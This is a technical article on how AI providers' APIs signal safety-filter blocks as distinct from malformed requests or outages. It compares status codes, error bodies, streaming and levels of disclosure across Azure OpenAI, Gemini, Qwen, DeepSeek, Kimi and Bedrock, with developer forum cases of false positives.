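# Should AI APIs tell developers when a safety filter, not a bug, blocked a request

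## How a request to an AI model fails, and what the response can say

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their AI models through application programming interfaces (APIs). A developer's program sends a request containing the text for the model to answer, the name of the model, some settings and a key that identifies the account. The provider's server returns a response, which is normally the model's answer but sometimes an error. The application's end users see this response only as the application presents it.

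Many providers run safety filters, systems separate from the main model that check requests or outputs and can block them. A filter is often a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories. A legitimate request that a filter blocks by mistake is called a false positive. To a developer, a safety block can look just like a typo in the code or an outage at the provider, because in each case the program receives no text. Each provider decides how clearly its responses distinguish these cases. A precise notice can save an honest developer hours of debugging, but it can also help people who are probing the filter by sending many varied requests to learn what it blocks.

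### The path of one request

Take an application that answers questions about household chemicals. An end user types a question, and the application sends it on to a model.

The server checks the key first. If the key is missing, revoked or expired, the server normally returns a 401, one of the three-digit status codes that begin every response in HTTP, the protocol of the web. (The code for success is 200.) A request fails at about the same point if the account has run out of credit or is sending requests too fast.

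The next possible failure is in the form of the request. The server must be able to parse it, and its fields must exist and contain allowed values. Google's *API errors*, the error reference for its Interactions API, gives an example in which a request has an unsupported tool type. The error message includes the wrong value, its position in the request and all the values that would have worked. A request can also exceed the provider's size limit. When this happens with Anthropic's API, according to its *Claude API errors*, the network company Cloudflare returns the error before the API servers receive anything.

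An input filter may then check the text of a well-formed request before the model receives it. If the filter blocks the request, the model never runs.

If the request passes, the model starts to write, and several unrelated things can then go wrong. The servers may be overloaded. The model may produce a tool call that the server cannot parse. It may use its whole output allowance on reasoning and leave nothing for the answer. The response then has status 200 and no content, and retrying does not help. *Errors and Debugging*, the error guide of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers' models, covers this case. The model may also write a polite paragraph declining to answer, which is a model refusal and does not involve a filter.

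An output filter may check the text while the model produces it or afterwards, and block it. Finally, the API sends the answer, and the connection can drop partway through. Real systems don't always follow this sequence, since checks can run alongside the model and some providers filter only the input or only the output.

### Four causes, four remedies

Setting aside keys and credit, which usually have errors of their own, four causes are easy for a program to confuse.

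The server cannot process a malformed request because its syntax, fields or values are wrong. The same request will fail in the same way if it is sent again, so the developer has to fix it.

When the fault is in the service, the developer's code is fine and the solution is to wait and try again. The usual method is exponential backoff, in which the program retries after a short wait and makes each further wait longer. Anthropic's official software library does this automatically, twice by default, after connection errors, rate limits and server errors. If the fault persists, the developer contacts support and quotes the request ID, a unique label that comes with every response.

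When a model refuses a request, the API call still succeeds. The response contains ordinary text, so the program has to read it to detect the refusal. The developer can add context, reword the instructions or accept the refusal.

When a safety filter blocks a request, the developer can reword or remove the passage, try a different model, ask the provider about special access, or tell the end user plainly what happened. Debugging will not help, because the code is correct, and neither will waiting, because the same text will go through the filter again. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that sending a blocked request to the same model again usually brings another block. This is harder to avoid in chat applications, which commonly resend the whole conversation with every turn. The offending turn is included each time, so the conversation stays blocked until the developer removes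 or rewords that turn.

Each of these remedies suits only one kind of failure, so misdiagnosis (treating a safety block as a fault in one's code or the service, or the reverse) wastes time. A developer who mistakes a block for an outage will retry the request, and one who mistakes it for a bug will search correct code. Someone who mistakes an outage for a block may spend an afternoon rewriting a prompt that had nothing wrong with it.

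### Where a response can name the cause

An HTTP response offers four places for the cause, and each has a different reader.

The status code is for general-purpose software, such as client libraries, proxies and monitoring tools, which act on it without any AI-specific logic. The response body can hold an error code, a short fixed string such as Google's `rate_limit_exceeded`, that the developer's program can branch on. The body usually also includes a message for whoever reads the log. Programs should not depend on the message's wording, because the provider may change it at any time. Anthropic advises developers to catch its typed errors rather than search the message for particular words.

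The fourth place is the stop reason (some providers call it the finish reason), a field that records whether generation ended because the answer was complete, because it reached the length limit, or because something intervened. The field appears only in responses that contain a result, so a program that looks only for errors will never read it. Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* recommends using this field to detect refusals.

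### What the status codes mean

The main HTTP status codes are currently defined in Request for Comments (RFC) 9110, an internet technical standard. Codes from 400 to 499 mean that the client, here the developer's program, seems to have erred. Codes from 500 to 599 mean that the server has failed or cannot do what the client asked. In both cases, the server should explain the error and indicate whether it is temporary or permanent. The standard has thus long recommended providing much of what a developer facing a safety block wants to know, though "should" in an RFC is a strong recommendation, not an obligation.

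None of the individual codes quite fits a safety block.

A **400 Bad Request** response means that the server "cannot or will not process the request" because of an apparent client error. "Will not" leaves room for a safety block, but the examples in RFC 9110 are bad syntax, bad message framing and deceptive routing. A question about bleach that a user typed into the developer's app can have none of these faults. Developers who receive a 400 look for a bug. OpenAI's general error guide, for instance, attributes its bad-request error to a malformed request or a missing parameter, and suggests checking the encoding, format and size of the data.

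**403 Forbidden** means that the server understood the request and refuses to fulfil it. This is the closest fit for a filter block, and OpenRouter uses 403 for policy blocks on that reasoning. The definition allows for refusals unrelated to credentials, and the server can give its reason in the response body. (It can also return 404 Not Found instead, to hide that a resource exists.) But developers associate 403 with access rights, and Anthropic uses it for keys that lack permission. OpenRouter also returns it for a spent budget, so a 403 from OpenRouter with no explanation could mean either a filter block or a spent budget.

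**422 Unprocessable Content** means that the request's syntax is right but the server was unable to process its instructions. A filter that blocks a question has processed and rejected it, so this code would be inaccurate. Developers might also get bad advice, since OpenAI's guide tells those who get this error to try the request again.

An HTTP 500 error means that the server met an unexpected condition. A 503 means that it is temporarily overloaded or under maintenance, and the server may add a header stating how long to wait. A safety filter that blocks a request is working as intended, so neither code describes the block accurately, and both can lead clients to retry.

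HTTP status code 451 at least concerns deliberate blocking. *An HTTP Status Code to Report Legal Obstacles* (Bray, 2016), published as RFC 7725, defines it for access that a server denies because of a legal demand. The response should state who made the demand, under which law, and which people and resources it covers. It should also identify the party that carries out the block, which may be an internet provider rather than the site itself. Bray's stated purpose was transparency, and he credits Terence Eden with observing that 403 did not really suit the case. A provider's own safety policy is not a legal demand, so 451 does not fit it either. Its adoption still shows that the standards process will accept a code for the reason behind a refusal. Bray also warns that clients cannot rely on seeing 451, because some authorities may want the demand itself kept secret.

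Under RFC 9110, a new status code for safety blocks would need review by the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that develops these standards. The RFC recommends codes that could apply to any kind of resource, so "Blocked by an AI safety classifier" would be too narrow. "Blocked under the operator's content policy" might pass, since forums and file hosts also block content. Older programs would gain little at first, because software must treat an unknown code as the general code of its class, and a new code in the 400s would be handled as a plain 400. Providers also use the existing codes inconsistently. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, lists an incorrect API key as a possible cause of a 400, where others return 401.

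### The standard error body

A better place for the detail is the body. Nottingham, Wilde and Dalal (2023), in *Problem Details for HTTP APIs*, start from the observation that status codes cannot always convey enough about an error. Their standard, RFC 9457, defines an error object with five fields and room for more:

- `type`, an address that identifies the kind of problem and ideally leads to documentation about it;
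- `title`, a short summary of that kind of problem, the same every time;
- `status`, a copy of the HTTP status code;
- `detail`, an explanation of this particular occurrence, which programs should not parse;
- `instance`, an identifier for this occurrence, useful when contacting support.

Any other information goes into extension members, which a program ignores if it does not recognise them. In the standard's example, a shop refuses a purchase with a 403. The `type` identifies the problem as lack of credit, the `detail` gives the balance as 30 and the price as 50, and an extension member repeats the balance as a number that the program can use.

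A safety block would fit the error format defined in "Problem Details for HTTP APIs". The status could be 403, the type could be "safety block" with its own documentation page, and extension members could hold a category or a "do not retry" flag. The standard was not written for this case, and it leaves every decision about content to the provider. It warns that error details can leak information useful to an attacker and tells designers to vet each field for that risk, but it also says `detail` should help the client correct the problem. These aims are easy to reconcile for most errors, but they can conflict for a safety filter, because the information that helps a chemistry teacher reword a question may help someone else get around the filter.

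Most large AI providers have their own error formats, which the standard does not try to replace. Anthropic's error body has a type, a message and a request ID, and Google's has a code and a message. Both providers could use these existing fields to tell developers clearly that a safety filter blocked a request.

### Why streaming limits the choice

Models generate their answers piece by piece, and many applications show each piece as it arrives, which is called streaming. Streaming complicates error reporting because HTTP gives each request exactly one final response, which begins with the status code. A server that has already sent "200" cannot change it later.

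OpenRouter sends a 200 status as soon as the model's provider accepts the request, before the model has produced anything. If an output filter then stops the answer partway through, the status remains 200 and the stream ends with an error event, a small message in the body that carries the error code. Requests without streaming can also return a 200 whose body contains only an error, so OpenRouter tells developers to check the body even when the status indicates success.

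Cutting the stream without any event when the filter fires would be a poor choice, because the cut would look like a dropped connection. Atlassian's *Forge LLMs API errors*, written for developers who use models on the company's software platform, treats a stream that ends without a finish reason as incomplete and as grounds for a retry. Some programs retry automatically. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, for example, resends the request after certain dropped connections.

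The alternative is to hold the text back until the checks are done. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes this as a first, mild measure against users who may be violating its policies. If the further checks fail, no text appears. A server that has sent nothing yet can still choose its status code. People notice the delay in a chat window, and OpenAI suggests showing a loading spinner.

Streaming limits where the provider can report a late block, but not how much the report can contain. Google sends the same code and message in a stream event as it would in an ordinary error body.

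### Six levels of disclosure

How much to reveal is a separate choice from where to put it. The options form a rough scale, from least to most.

| Level | What the developer receives | What the developer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Silent degradation | An ordinary-looking answer, deliberately weaker than usual | Nothing, short of noticing the drop in quality |
| Generic error | "Something went wrong" | Retry, search the code, ask support |
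| "Blocked for safety" | The cause and no more | Stop retrying, inform the end user, reword by guesswork |
| Category | The policy area, such as dangerous chemicals | Judge whether the block was a false positive, add context, count blocks by type |
| Score or threshold | How strongly the filter reacted, or the limit for blocking | Tell near misses from clear cases, adjust settings where the provider allows it |
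| Offending passage | The words that set off the filter | Change or delete those words |

Silent degradation differs from the other levels because the developer does not learn that anything happened. A fallback, in which a different and usually less capable model answers the flagged request, belongs at this level only if the provider does not disclose it. If the provider tells the developer, the fallback is an ordinary disclosed block with a substitute answer.

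Providers can mix the levels. Google's error list has specific codes for blocked generation, such as `prohibited_content` and `blocklist`, but also has `content_blocked`, which covers unspecified policy reasons. OpenRouter provides the most detailed level. According to the June 2026 version of its *Errors and Debugging*, a moderation error includes the reasons for the flag and up to 100 characters of the flagged text, and a block for prompt injection (text written to override a model's instructions) includes the phrase that matched. Neither includes a score, so a provider can skip that level and go straight from category to passage.

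### One block, reported in two ways

Suppose the household chemicals application retries every failed request three times, with waits of one, two and four seconds. An end user asks which cleaning products should never be stored on the same shelf, and an input filter wrongly flags this as a question about making toxic gas.

In the first case, the provider reports the block as a 500 server error. The program sends the same question four times, and the filter blocks it each time. If the application also uses a library like Anthropic's, which by default retries twice after a server error, each of the four attempts becomes three requests, for a total of twelve. The end user waits more than seven seconds and then reads that the service is down. The developer finds server errors in the log, sees no incident on the provider's status page, and writes to support.

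Automatic retries can do damage beyond the delay. Under OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation whose requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach high risk thresholds gets an error and a warning email. It loses access to the model if such requests continue past a set period, usually seven days. If retries count towards those thresholds, a retry loop makes a harmless application look like a persistent offender. An output filter can also cost developers money, because under Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* as of May 2026, they paid for the text the model had written up to the refusal.

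In the second case, the provider returns a 403 with the error code `safety_block`. The library retries only connection errors, rate limits and server errors, so it does not retry this one, and the number of requests falls from twelve to four. The four remain because the program's own loop still retries every failure. If the developer adds a few lines to stop the loop when this code appears, the program sends only one request. The end user then learns immediately that a filter blocked the question and can rephrase it, and the failure appears in the log as a safety block instead of an outage. This requires the provider to reveal only the third level on the scale, with no category, score or passage.

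## Azure OpenAI: a safety block reported as a bad request

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Azure OpenAI, a service on its Azure cloud platform. Microsoft adds its own safety filter, which checks both the prompt and the model's answer. As of April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a blocked prompt produces an HTTP 400 error, the status for a bad request, with a code that identifies the filter as the cause. Other fields in the error usually show the type of harm and its severity. Software that checks only the status code will handle the block like any other bad request.

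### The error, field by field

The filter's main classifiers rate text as safe, low, medium or high in four categories of harm: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. By default, Microsoft blocks anything rated medium or high. Other classifiers look for jailbreak attempts (prompts written to make a model break its rules) or for known text and code. Instead of a severity level, they report whether they detected something and whether the filter blocked it. The classifier for known code also cites a public GitHub repository where the code appears, with the repository's licence.

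Microsoft's *Content filtering*, from October 2024, gives a full sample of the error for a blocked prompt.

| Field | Value in the sample | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| `status` | 400 | The API treats the call as a bad request |
| `code` | `content_filter` | The safety filter caused the error |
| `param` | `prompt` | The problem is in the prompt |
| `type` | null | Nothing |
| `message` | A sentence about Azure's content policy, with a link | Change the prompt and retry |
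| `code`, inside `innererror` | `ResponsibleAIPolicyViolation` | The block is a policy decision |
| `content_filter_result`, inside `innererror` | Hate and self-harm: high, filtered. Violence: medium, filtered. Sexual: safe, not filtered | Which categories caused the block, and how severe each was |

The April 2026 overview has a shorter example with the same status, code and parameter, and an error that a developer posted that June still had the inner fields. So Azure discloses the category and a rough score on a four-level scale, but not the offending words. Google returns more detailed scores for some filters.

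The severity is useful because customers can change the threshold. For each category, and separately for prompts and answers, they can block everything from low upwards, everything from medium upwards, or only high. A developer whose harmless prompt comes back as "violence, medium" knows which setting would let it through, though that setting would also let through every other prompt with the same rating. Customers need Microsoft's approval to switch the filter off or have it report without blocking.

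Successful responses can include the ratings too. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* shows a response with separate ratings for the prompt and the answer. Both developers and people probing the filter can use these ratings to spot prompts that come close to the threshold.

The field names vary more than the table shows. *Content filter and policy violation issues when using openAI API* (syyu, 2024), posted in September 2024, includes two errors. One followed the format above. The other had the code `content_policy_violation`, the type `invalid_request_error`, and an inner object spelled `inner_error`. It listed only the jailbreak category, with "detected" and "filtered" both set to false, so no listed category explained the block. A program written to detect only the first format would have missed this error.

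### A blocked answer looks like a success

If the filter blocks the model's answer instead of the prompt, the response has status 200 and the finish reason `content_filter`. The response usually contains no text, though a long answer may come back in part. When a program asks for several answers at once, each has its own finish reason, so the filter can block one and leave the rest. In a stream, text arrives until the filter detects something, and the last piece carries the finish reason. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes an asynchronous mode, which delivers text before the filter has finished checking it. An application that uses this mode has to be able to remove text the end user may already have read.

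Developers therefore need an error handler to catch blocked prompts, and they need to check the finish reason to catch filtered answers. They also need to check whether the filter ran at all. If it is down or too slow, Azure completes the request without filtering and still returns status 200. The only sign is an error object with the code `content_filter_error` in the filter results, which Microsoft advises developers to look for.

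Azure sometimes blocks an answer without identifying the category that triggered the filter. In *Content filters hitting with no explanation despite being set to annotate only* (April 2026), LaBossiere described asking GPT-5.2 what a particular company does. The response contained a short apology and gave `content_filter` as the reason it was incomplete, but the field for the filter results was null. LaBossiere had set the filter for copyrighted text to report without blocking. A volunteer moderator attributed the block to a second layer of filtering that customers cannot configure, but cited no documentation.

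Yoshioka (2025) describes a similar apology in *Azure OpenAI*. With all configurable filters off, the Japanese word for dorayaki, a pancake filled with bean paste, produced a refusal and the status `incomplete`. Writing the first two characters in the other Japanese syllabary fixed the problem. Microsoft's moderator thought the model itself had probably refused. That is possible, but a model refusal is normally a completed answer, so the `incomplete` status makes this one look more like LaBossiere's safety block. Without a stated reason, Yoshioka could not tell which it was.

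Client software can also hide a blocked answer. Pydantic AI, a Python library for building AI agents, raises an error by default only when the blocked response is empty. If the response contains a partial answer or an apology, the library returns that text as normal output. Developers who want an error every time have to turn on an option described in Pydantic's *Raise Content Filter Error*.

### One status code for two problems

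Suppose an application's 400 errors double on the day of a new release. The release may have broken a field in the request, or it may have added a feature that leads users to ask about medicines and trigger the safety filter. A monitoring tool that counts only status codes would show the same increase in both cases. The developer has to read individual error responses to tell which happened, and can do so only if the application logged the response bodies.

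Even example code often skips this distinction. A Microsoft .NET sample written to demonstrate content filtering handles every exception the same way, by printing its message. A person watching the console can read the cause, but the program treats a safety block like any other failure.

The guides that developers find when they search for an error can make things worse. Portkey, which runs a gateway between applications and model providers, publishes a library of error explanations. Its entry *content_policy_violation_error* covers the exact message that Azure returns for a blocked prompt. The entry lists incorrect or expired API keys first among the common causes, followed by rate limits, an invalid payload and network trouble, for which it suggests inspecting the traffic with the packet analyser Wireshark. The content policy is fifth. Most of the page explains 400 errors in general, although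 the message at the top rules out the first four causes.

A second Portkey entry for the same message lists the content policy first and notes that a wrong key is not the specific reason for this error. A developer who finds the first entry instead may replace a working key and capture network packets before checking the prompt.

Some programs keep retrying a blocked prompt. *Avoiding jailbreak flag at a Generation flag in RAG* includes a log line from May 2025 that shows Azure's filter error on the fifth attempt at one question. The question, in Polish, was about the types of capital ties that matter when a bank groups borrowers by credit risk. Azure's error message may encourage these retries, since in it Azure asks the developer to modify the prompt and retry, and an automatic retry sends the prompt again without modifying it.

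Developers can also mistake a bug for a filter block. In the thread that syyu started, another developer, Axel B. Andersen, had two faults that looked like one problem. Andersen wrote that part of the trouble came from a model version that sometimes left out a message's content field. A newer version fixed that, but the filter still flagged the prompt as a jailbreak attempt until Andersen changed it.

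### Harmless prompts that the filter blocked

Developers regularly report false positives on Microsoft's support forum. Their posts show what developers can work out from the error, but not how often the filter makes mistakes.

*Azure OpenAI API* (dw-eastwind, 2026), a forum post from 11 June 2026, describes a system that prepares price quotes for industrial safety equipment. A customer had asked for a gas detection tube, a common instrument for measuring low concentrations of gas in workplaces, and Azure returned a 400 error. The error's inner fields showed medium severity in one category, related to physical harm, and nothing else of concern. Without searching the code for a bug, the developer concluded that the product name probably contained a chemical term that the filter had flagged out of context, and asked whether the sensitivity was adjustable. It is, and blocking only high severity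 in that category would let the query through.

*Azure OpenAI content_filter 400 errors blocking safe vaccine misinformation correction in healthcare* (Rota, 20 May 2026) describes a vaccination helpline's voicebot that answers patients' questions from official public health material. It could answer "Are vaccines safe?" and even "Do they contain poisons?", but "I heard they cause autism. Is this true?" produced a 400 error every time, on several bots, so the patients most in need of a correction got none. The application also switched to its backup routine, which Rota had not intended for this case.

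Rota's instructions told the model to stay factual and not to debate misinformation. They probably made no difference, because by default Microsoft checks the latest user message for the four categories of harm. A volunteer moderator thought the filter was treating the question as medical misinformation, which is not one of Microsoft's categories. He suggested rewriting such questions in neutral clinical language before sending them to Azure, but the application would have to recognise them first. The mention of autism may have triggered the hate category, which covers disability, but this is a guess. The category ratings would have shown which category triggered the block, but the error in Rota's post includes only the code and the status.

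The block reported in *Error* (Aparna, 2025) is harder to explain. On 24 January 2025, Aparna, a developer, reported that the filter had blocked a Japanese sentence saying that a piston's compression ring keeps the gap between the piston and cylinder wall airtight and carries heat from the piston to the cylinder. Japanese is one of the eight languages in which Microsoft has specifically trained and tested the filter. A Microsoft moderator ran the same sentence without any problem and suggested that the region, model version or filter settings might differ. The error message Aparna quoted gave no category and did not specify whether the filter had blocked the prompt or the answer, so neither of them had much information for finding the cause.

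In another report, *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, the filter blocked an instruction in French that told a chatbot to ask each new user whether they preferred the formal or informal form of address. The error labelled the instruction "Sexual (medium)". A developer can tell from this label that the filter made a mistake, though not why, and can attach the label to a complaint.

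### The policy error of 31 March 2026

A different error appeared at about 4 p.m. Pacific time on 31 March 2026. In *Your request contains invalid content filter policy. Please provide a valid policy*, Khazraie Zamanpour (2026) reported that every model returned the message in that title with status 400, and asked what had changed.

According to Microsoft's documentation, the API returns this message, with the code `InvalidContentFilterPolicy`, when a request names a filter configuration that doesn't exist. Azure customers can create several configurations and select one for a single request by putting its name in the `x-policy-id` header. Microsoft advises developers who get the error to check the name. A typo in the header would explain one failed request, but not easily why all of a customer's models started failing at the same time.

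On 8 April, Microsoft's moderator, Manas Mohanty, publicly noted that replacing the content filters with new ones had solved the problem on a DeepSeek model, and shared this as a workaround. He had also asked for request identifiers to investigate further, but he did not name a cause. The workaround suggests that something had gone wrong with the stored filter configurations or their links to the models, but Microsoft did not confirm this or say whether it was at fault.

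The filter had not judged anyone's prompt to be harmful. A developer who noticed "content filter" in the message might still have reworded prompts, and a program that searches messages for those words would have counted these failures as safety blocks. A developer who relied on the 400 status would have looked for a mistake in the request. Only the error code in the response distinguished this failure from a safety block.

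### What client libraries do with the error

Many developers never see Azure's original error because a library or gateway translates it first. LiteLLM, an open-source library for calling many providers' models through one interface, converts the providers' errors into the types that OpenAI's own library uses. According to LiteLLM's *Exception Mapping*, a safety block becomes a `ContentPolicyViolationError`, a subtype of `BadRequestError` that keeps the 400 status.

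The subtype lets code written for OpenAI's errors keep working, but a program that catches `BadRequestError` catches safety blocks along with malformed requests. To treat them differently, the developer has to check for the more specific type first. LiteLLM can then use the distinction to fall back to a model that the developer has chosen in advance.

LiteLLM has to detect a safety block before it can translate it. Part of its code does this by searching the error text for phrases, such as a sentence about a task that failed because of "our safety system". This is fragile because LiteLLM can mistake a safety block for an ordinary bad request if the provider rewords its message. The library has few alternatives when a provider offers no stable error code.

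The translation can also lose or move information. LiteLLM's documentation from October 2026 shows Azure's category ratings in an extra field, `provider_specific_fields`. But in the sample response from LiteLLM's gateway, the main `code` field contains "400" where Azure had `content_filter`. A program that checks this field for Azure's string would miss safety blocks when its requests go through the gateway. The original inner code is still in the response, nested several levels down.

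Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, a toolkit for building AI applications, used to wrap the safety filter's error in a general exception that hid the details. The project merged a fix in January 2024, after the GitHub user orsharab raised the issue.

Troubleshooting advice needs as much care as error messages. LiteLLM's *Diagnosing Errors* explains how to tell whether a failure came from the gateway or the provider. For any provider error, it recommends checking the provider's status page, adjusting rate limits or retrying later. A safety block counts as a provider error under this definition, but none of these steps will clear it.

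### Shorter errors from Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek

Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, also reports safety blocks with a 400, but discloses less. Qwen Cloud's *Content moderation, input/output guardrails, and responsible AI practices across all modalities*, as of April 2026, lists the code `data_inspection_failed` and three possible messages. The messages cover input that may contain inappropriate content, output that may contain it, and "input or output", which doesn't tell the developer which of the two to check. The error gives neither the category of harm nor its severity. In a sample from Alibaba Cloud, a request for a plan to rob a bank returns a code, one sentence and a request ID.

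One advantage of the scheme over Azure's is that blocked outputs also return a 400, so a developer who handles that code catches blocked inputs and outputs in one place. Image and video jobs, which run in the background, report the code in the task's result. Separate codes cover suspected intellectual property infringement and blocks under a customer's own rules. Qwen Cloud also tells developers not to show the raw messages to end users, and to limit each user's request rate, partly to stop anyone "probing for moderation boundaries".

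Some error explanations use terms that are obscure to outsiders. Qwen Cloud warns that image requests may fail if the image does not comply with "green network verification". Alibaba Cloud likewise wrote in its Chinese error list in May 2025 that the "green net" (绿网) had intercepted suspected sensitive content. A developer unfamiliar with the phrase might well start checking a firewall. The quick troubleshooting table in Alibaba Cloud's *Error codes*, from November 2026, does not help with safety blocks either, because it describes a 400 as an invalid request and recommends checking the parameters and format. It does, however, direct readers to the specific code and message.

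DeepSeek's documentation had even less information about safety blocks. As of May 2025, DeepSeek's *错误码* ("Error codes") defined a 400 as a badly formatted request body, to be corrected as the error message indicated. Wrong parameters had their own code, 422. The list had no entry for a safety block, so developers couldn't use it to recognise one or find out what to do about it.

Kimi, the model service of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses the same status code but avoids this problem by giving safety blocks their own error type. As of August 2026, Kimi's *Error codes* lists malformed requests under 400 with the type `invalid_request_error`, and safety blocks under 400 with the type `content_filter` and advice to change the prompt. The safety block's message mentions only "high risk", without a category, but a program can tell the two errors apart by comparing a single string.

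## Google: detailed scores for some filters, a bare label for others

Responses from Google's Gemini models contain a block reason if a safety filter stops the prompt and a finish reason if it stops the output. In the `generateContent` API, which was Google's main interface to Gemini until June 2026, both arrive with HTTP status 200 (success), so a program that checks only for errors will miss them.

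A developer who wanted to handle these blocks could not find their status code in the documentation, so they asked in the Google forum thread *FinishReason*. The answer was 200, with the reason in the response body. Google's error list for this API covers malformed requests, wrong keys and overloaded servers, but has no entry for a safety block.

### Two places to look

A normal Gemini response contains one or more answers, which Google calls candidates, each with a finish reason. A blocked prompt normally produces no candidates. According to Google's *GenerateContentResponse*, the block reason comes in a separate object, `promptFeedback`, which a streamed response includes only in its first piece. When a filter blocks the output, the response still includes the candidate, but without its text.

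Zed, a code editor that can send prompts to Gemini, used to check only the candidates, so users got no feedback when Google blocked a prompt. In September 2025, a change to Zed's code by Bowers, *language_models*, added 18 lines that look for a block reason and show an error message. The new code treats every block reason as a refusal, including any that Google may add later. Users now learn that something stopped the request, but Zed's code doesn't distinguish a safety filter from the other causes that a block reason can cover.

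### What the labels mean

Five labels matter most to a developer whose request came back empty.

| Label | Applies to | Meaning | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `SAFETY` | Prompt or output | A filter found harmful content | Check the scores, reword, or change the threshold |
| `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` | Prompt or output | A fixed filter found prohibited content | Change the content, since there is no setting to adjust |
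| `SPII` | Output | A fixed filter found sensitive personal information | Remove the personal data |
| `RECITATION` | Output | The text may repeat an existing source | Make the prompt more distinctive |
| `OTHER` | Prompt or output | Any remaining reason | Guess |

`RECITATION` concerns copying more than harm. Google's *Troubleshooting guide* also recommends a higher temperature for these blocks, which makes the model's wording more random but wouldn't help with most safety blocks.

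`PROHIBITED_CONTENT` is harder to interpret. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, it usually means child sexual abuse material, so a developer who receives it has to consider whether an end user has committed a serious crime or the filter has made a mistake. But Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* also lists cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms that Gemini always blocks, and neither has its own label. The developer of a security tool could not tell from `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` alone which of these harms the filter had found.

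The finish reason can also indicate an ordinary fault. `MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL`, for example, means the model wrote a tool call that the server could not parse. A program that treats every unusual finish reason as a safety block would misdiagnose this fault.

### Why `OTHER` leaves developers guessing

Google describes `OTHER` differently in three places. The filter documentation says it covers all remaining reasons and adds that Gemini does not support every language. The API reference gives the prompt's language or "other harmful content" as examples. According to the troubleshooting guide, the label means that the request or answer may violate the terms of service or be "otherwise unsupported". The same label can therefore mean that a developer needs to translate a prompt in an unsupported language, or that they may need to remove users who are breaking the terms of service.

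In *Gemini-2.5-flash returning finishReason*, a developer sent an image of a product order and received one candidate with the finish reason `OTHER` and no text. All five adjustable filters were off. The request worked when the developer removed the image or painted over the sensitive details in it, including a name, an address, a telephone number and a tax number. A reply on Google's behalf explained that a fixed filter blocks personal information whatever the user's settings.

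Google defines its label for personal information, `SPII`, only for outputs. In this case the problem was in the input, but the API reported it as a finish reason, the signal for outputs. The developer found the cause by changing the input until it passed, which is also how someone probes a filter.

Other developers had less success finding the cause. The developers in *Receiving high volume of block_reason=&lt;BlockedReason.OTHER* were extracting details such as names and dates from routine documents when `OTHER` blocks became more frequent. One found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro blocked the same requests, but preview versions of Gemini 3 accepted them. The personal-information filter is a plausible cause, given what the documents contained, but nobody in the thread confirmed it. Because the blocked requests returned status 200, another developer worried that Google was charging for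 them.

In *Keep getting blockReason*, a developer used a Gemini model to operate the web pages of devices on a local network. The same prompt worked on one type of device but was blocked on another, with `OTHER` as the reason. Something on the second device's page had probably triggered the block, but the developer had no indication of what.

### Reading the scores

The adjustable filters give much more information. They rate each response for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Each category has two scores between 0 and 1, one for the probability that the text is harmful and one for the severity of the harm. Google also classes each score as negligible, low, medium or high.

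The probability and severity scores can differ. In an example from Google's *Safety settings*, "The robot punched me" may be more likely to count as unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though a reader may find the second more severe.

Google's sample response for a blocked output has the finish reason `SAFETY` and these ratings, here rounded to two decimal places:

| Category | Probability | Severity | Marked as blocked |
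|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous content | 0.95 (high) | 0.43 (medium) | Yes |
| Hate speech | 0.11 (negligible) | 0.28 (low) | No |
| Harassment | 0.11 (negligible) | 0.19 (negligible) | No |
| Sexually explicit | 0.23 (negligible) | 0.09 (negligible) | No |

By default, this API blocks a response if either the probability or the severity of harm reaches the developer's threshold, which can be low, medium or high. The dangerous-content filter rated the probability as high, so it would have blocked this response at any of the three thresholds. To avoid the block, the developer would have to reword the prompt or stop the filter from blocking altogether.

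In a second sample, the instructions tell the model to be as mean as possible, and the prompt asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. At the strictest threshold, the harassment filter blocks the answer, with medium ratings for both probability (0.72) and severity (0.31). Raising the threshold to high would let the answer through. Both samples have the finish reason `SAFETY`, so only the ratings show that the first developer has to change the prompt while the second can change a setting.

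Most developers will never see these ratings, however. The adjustable filters are off by default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, and a filter that is off returns no scores. The fixed filters can still block requests under the default settings, and they return only a label. The `BLOCK_NONE` setting returns the scores without blocking anything, but Google does not offer it to all customers.

### Does it matter who owns the filter?

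One possible justification for the difference is that developers control only some of the filters. They choose the thresholds of the adjustable filters, so they need to know how those thresholds work in practice. Google alone decides what the fixed filters block, so developers have no setting that a score would help them adjust. There is also a strong case against revealing how close an image came to passing the filter for child abuse material, since scores can help people probe the filter.

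But developers control only the threshold of an adjustable filter, which is less than this argument suggests. Google built the classifiers and defined the categories. Developers also have fewer ways to investigate a fixed filter, because they can't switch it off to see whether the problem disappears.

Ownership may justify withholding a score, but it is a weak reason to withhold the category. The `SPII` label comes from a fixed filter and has no score, yet it is specific enough to act on. If the developer with the product order had received that label, they would have known to check the sensitive details first.

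Amazon Bedrock, a service that provides models from several companies, lets customers define much more of the filter than Google does. A customer can set up a guardrail, a collection of filters with chosen strengths, and Bedrock can return a trace of what the guardrail did. According to *GuardrailContentFilter*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, the trace gives the type of content, the filter's confidence, the strength the customer set, and whether the filter blocked the text. Confidence has only four levels, so it is less precise than Google's scores. But unlike Google's sample response, the trace shows the customer's setting next to the filter's rating, so a developer can understand the decision from a single log entry.

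Classmethod's *[アップデート] Amazon Bedrock Guardrails の検出アクションで Detect モードが利用可能になりました*, a Japanese blog post about a mode that detects content without blocking it, includes a trace of this kind. The filter flagged the prompt as an insult, with high confidence and at high strength. The action was `NONE`, and the model still recommended songs by Pink and Harry Nilsson. A customer can use this mode to find false positives before they affect end users.

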